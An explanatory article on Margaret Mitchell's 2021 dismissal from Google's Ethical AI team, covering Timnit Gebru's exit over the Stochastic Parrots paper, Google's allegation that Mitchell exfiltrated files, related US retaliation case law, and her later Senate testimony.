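# Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google's Ethical AI team in February 2021, and Mitchell's later work at Hugging Face

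## The Ethical AI team and the dispute over Timnit Gebru

On 19 February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the computer scientist who had founded its Ethical AI team. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, in part by taking confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity, and the two sides have never agreed on why she was fired. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a report for Wired, quotes both statements and gives the fullest account of the preceding years. Much of that account relies on the memories of Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, and some of it on unnamed Google employees. The dispute began over Gebru, who led the team with Mitchell until December 2020.

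### How the team began

Mitchell specialized in software that produces language from images. In 2015 she was at Microsoft, building an app called Seeing AI that describes the world aloud to blind people, when she noticed worrying errors in the systems she was training. One described a pale-skinned figure as a "person" and a dark-skinned one as a "Black person". A picture of a burning oil depot got the caption "great view". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full time.

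Google published its first paper on fairness in machine learning a couple of weeks before Mitchell arrived, after months of internal argument over whether to address the subject publicly. Her own first paper there was about making smile detectors work for people of different races and genders. She had chosen smiles partly because they seemed harmless, but still sat through rounds of meetings with lawyers. Elsewhere in the company, she told Simonite, "people really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened." In late 2017 she formed a small team for ethical AI research and offered its help to Google's other groups.

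Gebru was then at Microsoft. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, published evidence that commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers. Several women who had worked at Google Brain, the lab that housed Mitchell's team, warned Gebru that the lab was hostile to women and people of color. She considered turning Google down until Mitchell offered to share leadership of the team. She started in September 2018.

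Two weeks after she left Google, Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that Mitchell had been about to quit two months after Gebru's arrival. Mitchell stayed, and the team grew to about 12 people. The pair persuaded executives to let them hire social scientists as well as computer scientists. For one such search, they read 300 applications by hand so that recruiters could not filter out certain groups, and hired two people.

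The team mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted it to change products, and sometimes it did. Gmail's Smart Reply feature suggests short answers to messages. Members of the team noticed that it made assumptions about gender, for instance defaulting to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. One of them raised this privately with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions altogether.

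A second case, involving face recognition, cost Google possible revenue. Microsoft and Amazon were selling the technology for almost any purpose, including policing. With the Ethical AI team's help, Google launched a service that recognized only public figures and sold it only to vetted media customers. The team also devised model cards, short standard documents that describe what an AI model is for and where it is likely to fail.

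The Ethical AI team did not have much authority. Google did not regularly assign engineers to the team's work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for product teams herself. Google had other groups working on what it called responsible AI, and Simonite describes them as more closely tied to the company's business priorities. Mitchell and Gebru reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Google Brain researcher whom both came to see as an ally.

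### Complaints before the crisis

Mitchell had raised complaints with people including Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Those complaints, and who heard them, matter to any claim of retaliation because retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a complaint.

In November 2018 thousands of Google employees walked out after the New York Times reported that an executive facing a sexual harassment accusation had left with a $90 million payout. Gebru joined them. She also wrote to an internal email list, Brain Women and Allies, about "toxic men" and the shortage of women in senior posts, and soon had a short meeting with Dean and someone from human resources. She and Mitchell then met with Dean. Both women were too anxious to eat at a lunch meeting that followed.

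Mitchell complained that performance reviews had unfairly branded her as uncollaborative and held back her promotions and raises. Gebru complained that a man with less experience had recently joined Google Brain at a higher level than hers. Dean said he would look into both complaints. Google promoted Gebru, and Dean told her that the hiring committee had not seen all of her résumé, an explanation she doubted. Mitchell got a different supervisor after further discussion. Simonite quotes neither the reviews nor any pay figures, so it is hard to judge whether the grievances were fair, but the promotion and the change of supervisor suggest that Dean did not think they were baseless.

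In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and two others circulated an internal document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams. It described women there as "punching bags" and accused senior managers of dismissing remarks about inequality as "temper tantrums". Mitchell also shared a chart on how to support marginalized colleagues. Both women had noticed that colleagues left them out of meetings and email threads. Mitchell treated this as a statistical question, asking how likely she was, compared with a male colleague, to miss an invitation she should have received.

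Gebru was the more outspoken of the two, and she admits that this made her enemies. She and another woman warned Dean about a male researcher who had previously been accused of sexual harassment. The man's lawyers later accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. Google told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating as soon as it received reports about the man. A Google researcher who did not have permission to speak to the press told Simonite that Gebru's behavior was "very far outside the norm", and that some colleagues avoided certain technical topics for fear of an argument about race and gender. The example given was a quarrel on a mailing list in the summer of 2020 over a new text-generating system. Gebru does not deny that the quarrel became heated, but says it did some good.

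### The Stochastic Parrots paper

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce text. Google announced in October 2019 that it was using one, called BERT, in its search engine, and in June 2020 its rival OpenAI drew wide attention with GPT-3. In September 2020, Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Two other responsible-AI teams had attended, but nobody from the Ethical AI team had.

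That same month, Gebru privately messaged Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, on Twitter to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of these models, according to KMIZ's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper on the subject together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of her team.

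In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) surveyed earlier findings to ask whether language models had become too big. They ran no new experiments. BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Switch-C, which Google introduced about two years later, had 1.57 trillion.

Their first objection to this growth is environmental. They cite an estimate that training one language model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argue that the people harmed by these emissions seldom benefit from the models. Residents of the Maldives, for example, may lose their islands to the sea, yet nobody is building comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.

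"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that even a very large collection of internet text does not represent everybody. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was trained on text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering can make the problem worse. One large collection dropped every page containing any of about 400 banned words, mostly sexual ones, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. The paper recommends budgeting for a dataset's documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover.

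The remaining arguments in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" are about meaning. The paper argues that a language model learns only from the form of text and stitches together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot", which is the source of the title. It concludes that a high score on a test of understanding does not show understanding, and that researchers who chase such scores neglect other approaches. It also argues that readers cannot help finding meaning in fluent prose, and gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

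People still argue about the phrase "stochastic parrot". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* holds that the criticism fails on some readings and stands on others, because nobody defined it clearly. Mitchell (2026), in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends the phrase as a name for the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. But Dean's objections in 2020 were about other parts of the original paper, those on energy and bias.

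The published paper lists four authors, the last of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to a note at the end, seven people did the work, and some had to remove their names because their employer required it. Bender (2022), in lecture slides titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, names all seven, including Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. "Shmargaret Shmitchell" is therefore Mitchell's own name, thinly disguised, on a paper that Google did not want its staff to sign. "The Aether" seems to be a joke about the way Google's objections had arrived.

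### How Gebru left Google

Gebru learned of those objections on Thursday 19 November 2020, when Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research, called her to a video meeting with about two and a half hours' notice. As Gebru recalls, Kacholia said that product leaders and others inside Google had found the paper unacceptable. Gebru was to retract it, or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues, by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

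Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Simonite, relying on Gebru's memory and notes she took at the time, reports that it contained no specific edits. Its complaints were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and it included a claim that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. On Friday, Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". On Monday, Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

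On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team could cope.

The other email went to Brain Women and Allies, and Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. In it, Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, "because it doesn't make a difference". She described the order to retract the paper, accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested seeking outside pressure, such as from Congress.

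The next evening, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox. Kacholia wrote that Google would not meet Gebru's conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of Gebru's message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru says that Google fired her. Dean told staff in an email on 3 December that Google accepted "her decision to resign", and the company referred Fortune (2020) to that email when asked about the case. Gebru told VentureBeat that she had never offered to resign. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes a tweet in which she said she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her vacation.

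The two sides disagree about whether Gebru resigned, but they agree that she set conditions and said she would leave if Google refused them. Those facts fit Dean's description of her departure as a resignation. Kacholia's email does not fit it very well, because Google chose the date and gave her conduct as a reason, which it did not need to do to accept a resignation.

Dean complained that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks for review, and that someone had approved it for submission without waiting for the reviewers. He also said it "ignored too much relevant research" because it discussed the environmental impact of large models without covering newer work that had made them more efficient, and raised bias without covering recent work on reducing it.

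Gebru's and Dean's accounts of the timing may both be true, since Dean's complaint was about the draft, and people at Google could have known about the paper before there was a draft to review. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began and had heard nothing useful from them in two months. Dean had known about it since October, when he told her that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

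The complaint about missing research is weaker. MIT Technology Review obtained an early draft and found 128 references, including several efforts to shrink the models, cut their computing costs and measure their bias, which the authors judged insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said publicly that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Authors can also add missing citations quickly, and reviewers for the conference accepted the paper. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the decision. Simonite could not establish who first objected or why. Some people at Google suspected a wish to protect a profitable technology, while others suspected a turf war with rival responsible-AI teams. Google said it had been so guarded with Gebru because managers feared she would spread their feedback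 around the company.

Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that an open letter supporting Gebru had more than 1,400 signatures by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google employees. By 15 December, more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed, according to MIT Technology Review. Gebru told the magazine she was worried about retaliation against the people she had left behind. About two weeks after her exit, the rest of the team wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to demand an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment.

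Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help show Google could police itself. She was now leading the team without Gebru and was confident that racism and sexism had played a part in what had happened. Gebru had lost her corporate account, including her email. Mitchell still had hers, which, according to Simonite's unnamed sources inside Google, held notes she had kept on incidents she believed were discriminatory.

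## The account search and Google's grounds for dismissal

In January 2021 Mitchell ran an automated script on her corporate account to look for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google's security systems locked the account, and on 19 January Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's email appeared not to be working. Gebru added that Google had apparently told Mitchell the lockout would last "at least a few days". Mitchell remained locked out until Google dismissed her on 19 February.

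### The lock and Google's first statement

When VentureBeat asked Google whether Mitchell was still an employee, a spokesperson replied with a statement about account security that Google also gave to other outlets. According to the statement, Google's systems automatically lock a corporate account when it is at risk "due to credential problems", which could mean a stolen password, or when activity on the account triggers "an automated rule involving the handling of sensitive data".

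Google said its systems had detected the day before that an account "had exfiltrated thousands of files" and passed them to several accounts outside the company. It said it had explained this to the employee and was investigating "as part of standard procedures". Exfiltrating data means moving it out of a company's systems without permission.

The statement did not specify which trigger had applied, but Google's description fits the rule about sensitive data. Such a rule locks an account based on its activity, without needing a manager's approval. That is some evidence that the lock was not retaliation for Mitchell's public criticism of the company over the previous weeks. On 19 January itself she tweeted about Pichai's planned meeting with leaders of historically Black colleges and universities. She wrote that Google could try to undo the damage it had done to Black women, or it could take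 "the tokenism approach" and look for more Black people to like it.

Axios' *Scoop* reported that tweet alongside the news of the lock, but the tweet probably came too late to have caused the lock. *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021), time-stamped 7:52 on Wednesday morning, New York time, quoted Google's statement. Google therefore most likely wrote the statement on Tuesday, so "yesterday" in the statement would mean Monday 18 January, the day before the tweet.

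The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees had formed that month and Mitchell had joined, objected to the statement. Engadget's *Google is investigating an AI researcher over the handling of sensitive data* (2021) quotes the union's complaint that Google had tried to damage her reputation with claims "they're allegedly still investigating". The union had a point, because Google issued the statement in reply to questions about Mitchell, though it did not name her, and the word "exfiltrated" already implied that she had done something forbidden.

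### What the script searched

Most public information about the script comes from unnamed sources, whose descriptions vary. In January, a source told Axios that Mitchell had been looking through "her messages" for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. A month later, a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* described an effort to search "corporate correspondence" for evidence of discrimination and harassment. In June, sources inside Google told Simonite that the script was meant to retrieve Mitchell's own notes on discrimination from her corporate Gmail account.

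Kahn (2021) writes in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Mitchell said she had used automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, but he does not quote her words.

All of these descriptions would fit a search of Mitchell's own mailbox, which would have contained messages from colleagues and notes to herself, though "corporate correspondence" could be read to mean other people's mail. None of these reports describes her breaking into anyone else's account, and Google's two public statements did not accuse her of that.

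Google accused Mitchell of sending files to outside accounts. The unnamed sources described a script searching her mailbox, which would not by itself move anything out of the company, and they did not mention any transfer. Google's statements did not mention a script. It is reasonable to connect the script to the files, since a script can collect thousands of emails quickly and Google may have counted each email as a file. But nobody has publicly shown that the files Google counted were the ones the script found.

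It is also unclear who received the files. Axios reported that Mitchell had shared them with "people outside the company", but Google referred to "multiple external accounts", which could include Mitchell's private email address. Saving copies for herself might still have broken Google's rules, but it would be much less serious than passing them to a competitor.

### The week of the dismissal

Google gave no public account of the investigation's progress for a month, and meanwhile reorganized the work that Mitchell and Gebru had led. On 18 February, it put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who would report to Dean, Grant and Bass (2021) reported. Croak, who is Black, was then working on site reliability and had done pioneering work on carrying voice calls over the internet. None of her work related directly to ethical AI, according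 to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). But when Gebru mentioned the draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper to her in 2020, Croak said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, Simonite reports.

Members of the Ethical AI team told Axios that the company's moves kept surprising them. One of them, Alex Hanna, tweeted that day that there had been "zero accountability" for the events of the previous three months.

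On Friday 19 February, Dean told staff in a memo that Google had finished the review of Gebru's exit that Pichai had promised in December. Google declined to disclose its findings. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," Dean wrote. He apologized, but NDTV noted that he did not apologize directly to Gebru.

Dean also announced several policy changes. Human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures, and Google would more than double its employee retention staff, according to SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits*. Diversity goals would count in performance reviews for vice presidents and above, and Axios reported that part of their pay would depend on those goals. Google also promised a simpler process for publishing research, with firmer guidance on the company's priorities. A Google source later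 told Simonite that this guidance meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics, which was hardly a concession to a team whose leaders had fought over that kind of input.

When Axios asked about Mitchell that Friday, she was still an employee and Google would not give an update. Hours later she tweeted, "I'm fired." She had been locked out for 31 days, counting from 19 January, slightly less than the five weeks Kahn reported.

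Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director at Google, and a company lawyer told Mitchell's team about her dismissal at a meeting called at short notice. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the team got little explanation (Dave and Dastin, 2021). Google had announced new procedures for sensitive departures that same day, but it is hard to see much sign of them in how it handled this one.

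In a one-sentence public explanation, Google said that its review of "this manager's conduct" had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". The explanation described the kind of material in the files but omitted the number of files and the outside accounts they went to, both of which Google had described in January.

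The new description could be consistent with what the unnamed sources said about the script. Notes on how managers had treated Gebru would very likely contain private information about colleagues. Emails about a disputed research paper could also count as business-sensitive, especially since the paper criticized technology Google used in its search engine. Mitchell could have seen the messages as evidence of discrimination while a security team saw them as confidential data.

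### Who reviewed the case

Google told Reuters that it opened the investigation on 19 January and dismissed Mitchell after investigators and a review committee recommended disciplinary action. It did not identify the committee or say who made the final decision.

Google's *Building on our Workplace Commitments* (2020), a plan published five months earlier, gives some idea of how such a case might have been handled. The plan was part of reforms largely concerned with sexual harassment and retaliation. It included a new Employee Disciplinary Committee, which would review recommended punishments in cases involving senior leaders or certain kinds of misconduct. If the business side disagreed with the investigators and that committee, a separate Corrective Action Committee would make the final decision. The "review committee" in Mitchell's case may have been the Employee Disciplinary Committee,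 but neither Google nor Reuters said so.

The plan also shows that Google had penalties other than dismissal available. Google mentioned final written warnings and intended to make more use of coaching as a disciplinary measure. Its existing practice was to refuse severance pay to anyone it dismissed for misconduct.

### The code of conduct

Google revises its code of conduct from time to time. The version of 17 January 2024 is three years newer than Mitchell's case, so the text in force in early 2021 may have differed in places. Most of the relevant parts are older, however. An undated copy on Diffchecker, a site for comparing texts, dates from when the preface still opened with "Don't be evil", and it has the same sentences on dismissal and retaliation. A copy printed in September 2014 already had a chapter on confidentiality.

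The 2024 code allows employees to disclose confidential information to an outside party only as needed for their work and under a nondisclosure agreement. They may look at colleagues' personal data only as local law and Google's internal policies permit. Google may read communications on its corporate systems when it has a business need, such as investigating suspected misconduct. If the 2021 code had a similar rule, Mitchell could not expect notes in her corporate Gmail account to stay private from the company.

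The code also encourages employees to complain, ending with the line "if you see something that you think isn't right – speak up!" Alabama Public Radio's *Ousted Black Google Researcher*, an NPR story from December 2020, quotes that line, so it was in the code before Mitchell's search. Employees can take concerns to a manager, human resources, the ethics office or a company helpline, and suspected breaches of the law to a government agency. Google "prohibits retaliation against any worker" who reports a possible violation or takes part in an investigation of one.

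An employee could follow the code's advice to speak up and still break its confidentiality rules. The code has no exception for evidence of discrimination and does not explain whether employees may copy records to support a complaint. If the files were what Google described, sending them to outside accounts without an agreement would have broken the confidentiality rules, whatever Mitchell's reason. Google could punish the transfer under its code, but the ban on retaliation would still have prohibited using it as an excuse to punish the complaint.

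### How strong Google's case was

If Google described the files accurately, it had good reasons to act. The colleagues whose private data left the company had presumably not agreed to that, and their data would have been no safer even if Mitchell meant well. A company that excused such transfers whenever it sympathized with the motive would have to decide which causes deserved an exception. Mitchell was also a manager, and Google had committed in its 2020 plan to stress that it held managers to a higher standard.

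The procedure Google described was also more careful than the one it had used with Gebru, whose employment it ended the day after she sent her two emails. In Mitchell's case, an automated rule apparently started the process, Google investigated for a month, and both the investigators and a committee recommended discipline before Google dismissed her.

The automated rule can explain why Google locked the account, but people chose to dismiss Mitchell rather than warn her, and Google did not publicly explain why. The higher standard for managers also required them to make sure that people "are comfortable raising concerns", and that duty applied to the executives above Mitchell as much as to her. The investigators and committee may have been thorough, but they worked for the company whose conduct Mitchell was trying to document.

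Google also published very little that an outsider could check. It did not release the files or a list of them, so "business-sensitive documents" could mean product plans or emails about Gebru's paper. It did not name the recipients or cite the clauses it believed Mitchell had broken. It said the violations "included" exfiltration, which suggests there were others, but it did not describe them. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the files, since releasing them would have exposed the same colleagues again, but it does not explain why Google could not cite the clauses or say whether the outside accounts belonged to Mitchell, her lawyers or somebody else.

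## Mitchell's account and the points in dispute

Mitchell's public case against Google was mostly about Gebru. A minute before announcing her firing, she tweeted that she was "in too much pain to articulate much of anything useful". Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) quotes the rest of the tweet, where she wrote that firing Gebru had caused a "domino effect of trauma" and that she believed "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma." Her lawyers tied the dismissal to her concerns about race and gender equity in a press release line quoted by Simonite. Neither the tweets nor that line addresses the files that Google accused her of taking.

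### The essay on Gebru's exit

Mitchell explained her view of Gebru's exit in an undated essay, which she must have written after Google ended Gebru's employment on 2 December 2020. On 19 February 2021, the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Fortune (2021) reported that she had pinned a link to the essay on her Twitter account. The timing matters to a claim of retaliation because Google cannot have locked her corporate account over an essay it had not seen, but the essay was public by the day of her dismissal and could have influenced the people deciding whether to dismiss her.

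In the essay, Mitchell explained why she thought there was discrimination to look for. She wrote that racism and sexism seemed to have fueled Gebru's firing, and she named Dean and Kacholia as the people who should take responsibility. In her view, they had treated Gebru as irrational and publicly belittled her scholarship, and they owed her an apology. The essay does not mention the script, the files or the locked account, so it does not answer Google's charge.

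Mitchell's explanation was partly that jobs in large companies come with different incentives. She argued that senior people's incentives carry more weight, so a bad idea at the top is hard for anyone below to stop. In her own research, she imagined a good future and worked backwards to what researchers should study now. She thought this needed people with varied experiences who felt they belonged, and that firing Gebru showed the same lack of foresight she saw in technology generally.

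Mitchell's essay offers little evidence of discrimination. The closest she comes to a specific example is a footnote saying that none of Gebru's fellow researchers had to obey orders from a "single-blind" review, in which the reviewers know who the author is but the author does not know who they are. She linked to research on how that kind of review affects women. If Google did impose this on Gebru alone, it would be a good reason for suspicion, but the essay does not compare her case with any other paper.

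Mitchell also wrote that she and Gebru had just become staff research scientists, a rank she compared to academic tenure, and that they had thought it gave them some job security. The promotion makes it harder to argue that Google dismissed Mitchell for her complaints of 2018 and 2019, because it came after them. Her better argument is that Google's attitude changed after Gebru's exit, when Mitchell became one of the company's most prominent internal critics.

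### What her supporters said

The Alphabet Workers Union's *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) came out the day after news of the lockout. It described the lockout and Gebru's exit together as "an attack on the people who are trying to make Google's technology more ethical". The union credited Mitchell with building a coalition on fairness across Google's products. Many members of the Ethical AI team belonged to the union.

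The union wrote that its concern stood "regardless of the outcome of the company's investigation", so its statement is good evidence of how Mitchell's colleagues felt but poor evidence about the files. More usefully, the union said that Google usually refused to comment on personnel matters, yet had publicly described its suspicions about Mitchell within a day or so of locking her account.

In a tweet that The Next Web (2021) printed, Gebru said that Google had told Mitchell of her dismissal through her personal email address, the same way Gebru had learned of her own. She wrote that she was glad people had not fallen for the company's "bull", and told Google's vice presidents that she pitied them.

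### The Senate testimony

In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) gave a US Senate subcommittee a warmer account of her years at Google. She credited "the kindness and support of Google executives" for letting her start the Ethical AI team, and did not mention her dismissal. Her main criticism was that promotions and raises rewarded people for launching products, which left little reason to spend time foreseeing harm. She also wrote that at Hugging Face, the AI company she joined later, she was "permitted" for the first time to study how AI connected to policy.

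Her spoken answers to senators on 17 September 2024 were sharper. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), she said that technology companies like to be able to say they have ethics and safety teams, but usually exclude those teams from critical decisions. She added that people who work on safety are promoted more slowly because they cannot prove that a disaster they prevented would have happened, so they seldom become leaders who could change the company. Mitchell had complained to Dean about her own promotions years earlier, but she described this as a general pattern and did not mention her case.

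Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that all four witnesses had left AI companies over safety concerns. This description favored Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed for breaking its rules, and she did not correct him.

The part of Mitchell's testimony closest to her own experience is about whistleblowing. She wrote that a company can easily punish a whistleblower and claim a different reason, especially under at-will employment, which is common in the United States and lets an employer dismiss someone without showing good cause. She said this made whistleblower protections "virtually meaningless, as far as I can understand". She wanted a government-supported body to which technology workers could report harmful practices, much as people in finance can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

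At the hearing she said she had to work out for herself when an employee could blow the whistle and when doing so would break a nondisclosure agreement. Hendrix quotes her as saying, "It's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money." She described lawyers ready to seize on the smallest mistake, and said an employee might lose a job and then be unable to afford a lawyer. Mitchell did not present these remarks as a description of January 2021, though they can be read that way.

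Another witness, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, pointed out that many worrying practices in AI are legal, so existing whistleblower protections may not cover people who report them. Mitchell's complaints at Google did not have that problem, because federal law already bans race and sex discrimination and retaliation against people who oppose it.

### What she copied and who received it

Mitchell acknowledged searching emails for evidence about Gebru, according to Kahn's report on her dismissal, so the dispute is over what left Google and where it went. Google said the material was confidential, while Simonite's anonymous sources said it was her own notes. Bloomberg News wrote that Google had accused her of "downloading" files, which could mean only saving them to a computer, but Google itself alleged that the files had left the company.

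Google's account of the transfer is probably right in outline. Only Mitchell was better placed to know what the files were, and a false accusation that specific would have carried legal risk. The anonymous sources may also be right, because they described what Mitchell was looking for rather than what Google found. A script that searched for particular names or words could easily have collected much more than her notes.

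Who received the copies matters almost as much. Any sent to a lawyer would probably have been evidence, but sending them to friends or journalists would have exposed her colleagues' data to people who had no need of it.

### Whether her purpose excuses it

American courts have often had to decide whether an employee may copy an employer's documents to prove discrimination. The rulings below are only an analogy, since none was about Mitchell and the judges knew far more about the documents in their cases than the public knows about hers.

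The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Google has its headquarters, decided *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Company* in 1996. Dennis O'Day, a 46-year-old engineer, believed that his employer had refused him a promotion because of his age. That evening he returned to the plant and searched his supervisor's desk. In a file marked "personal/sensitive" he found a list ranking employees for layoff, which he photocopied and later showed to a colleague who was due to lose his job. The company laid O'Day off a month later and learned about the copying only after he sued.

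O'Day argued that he had been preserving evidence, and the company did destroy the handwritten list. The court weighed his right to oppose discrimination against the employer's need to control its staff, and decided for the employer. It held that the law protects reasonable opposition but is not "a license to flaunt company rules". The court already used this balancing test under Title VII, the federal law on race and sex discrimination at work. The Ninth Circuit's *11.3 Age Discrimination—Retaliation*, a guide to instructing juries, confirms that retaliation claims under the two laws follow the same standard.

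O'Day could still pursue his age discrimination claim. The Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that misconduct an employer discovers afterwards can reduce what it owes a worker, but does not cancel its liability for discriminating. To get even that reduction, the employer has to prove that it would actually have fired the worker for the misconduct.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), a different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, considered documents that an employee had given only to her lawyers. Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster who worked from home, had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them some customers' claim files. She admitted that the files did not show unequal pay. They were meant to help her remember times when her supervisor had retaliated against her. The company fired her for breaking its privacy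 policy, and the court upheld the firing.

The judges listed six things to consider:

- how the employee got the documents
- who received them
- what they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to the complaint
- why the employee handed them over
- how far the employer's privacy policy reached
- whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

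Mitchell would do better than O'Day on the first point, since no public account describes her going through another person's desk or mailbox. But Niswander also had proper access to her files, and the court still held that she had not obtained the evidence innocently, because she had searched them for it. Mitchell used a script to do much the same kind of search faster.

The last consideration could help her more. The court said Niswander could have taken notes about the retaliation instead of sending customers' files. Mitchell had reportedly taken notes, but kept them in an account that Google controlled. Gebru had lost access to her email when she left, so Mitchell had good reason to fear losing hers. She could have written an account from memory, or asked a lawyer to demand that Google preserve the mailbox, though neither would have given her the original records.

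Employees do sometimes win such cases. The Sixth Circuit discussed *Kempcke v. Monsanto*, a 1998 case in which a manager found documents on his company computer that seemed to reveal a plan to get rid of older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and Monsanto fired him. The appeals court in that case let his retaliation claim go ahead because he had come across the documents innocently and had not misused them. The ruling suggests Mitchell went too far in calling the protections virtually meaningless, at least where the complaint is about discrimination. But an Ohio employee of Ford lost even though he gave confidential profiles of his colleagues only to his lawyer.

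Mitchell would have had a reasonable argument under these rulings if she had sent only her own notes to herself or a lawyer. If the files also held product plans or private data unrelated to discrimination, she would probably have lost on this point, even if her motive was sincere.

### Whether Google would have dismissed someone else

Even an employee who has broken the rules can have a retaliation case if the employer used the breach as a pretext. The Sixth Circuit has said that an employee can show pretext by proving that the stated reason was false, was not the real motive, or was not serious enough to explain a dismissal. An employer that made a reasonably informed decision and honestly believed its reason does not lose just because the reason turns out to be wrong. Google's month-long investigation and review committee would help it make this defense.

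The Sixth Circuit has kept to this general approach. In *Protected Activity Does Not Shield Employees from Discipline for Workplace Misconduct*, a law firm's note to employers, Kolkmeyer (2026) reports another ruling that complaining about an employer does not protect a worker from discipline for misconduct.

In O'Day's case, the Ninth Circuit said courts should look at how an employer actually treats misconduct, because companies often threaten dismissal in their handbooks without carrying it out. McDonnell Douglas relied on its written rules and a sworn statement from a human resources employee that the company would have fired O'Day at once. The judges acknowledged that such a statement could be self-serving, but accepted it because O'Day offered nothing to rebut it. For Mitchell, the best rebuttal would be a record showing that another Google employee had moved similar files, had not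 criticized the company, and had kept the job.

Google's strongest evidence is the number of critics it did not dismiss. By January 2021, Kahn reported, 2,700 Google employees had signed the open letter supporting Gebru. Alex Hanna and Nicolas Le Roux criticized the company in public while they worked there. Simonite reported that Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, emailed colleagues to complain that company lawyers had changed a paper on large language models to play down the problems it reported, and compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". So Google did not usually dismiss people for criticism alone, and it did not accuse these critics of taking files.

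The evidence that Google dismissed Mitchell for her criticism is circumstantial. She was a more troublesome critic than most because she co-led the team, had a large public following and was collecting evidence about named executives. Google removed both of the small team's leaders within three months, and it did not explain why a warning would not have been enough for Mitchell. It is quite possible that the security breach was real and that executives also welcomed a reason to dismiss her.

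Google would probably have punished anyone it caught sending thousands of confidential files to outside accounts. It is much less clear whether the company would have dismissed a well-liked researcher who had emailed some old notes home. Which case Mitchell's more closely resembles depends on the same missing facts about what the files were and who received them.

### What it cost Google

Some of the reaction was to Gebru's exit alone. David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned over it. In April 2021, several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and corporate labs to set up ways to blow the whistle. Savannah Thais of Princeton, one of the paper's contributors, told Simonite that Gebru's firing had pushed the issue into the mainstream.

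Samy Bengio, who had managed both Gebru and Mitchell, left Google after working on AI there for 14 years. A Reuters item of 4 May 2021, carried on NDTV's news summary page *Margaret Mitchell*, said that Apple had hired him and that he had left Google after it fired colleagues including Gebru and Mitchell. The order of events does not prove that the dismissals were his reason for leaving.

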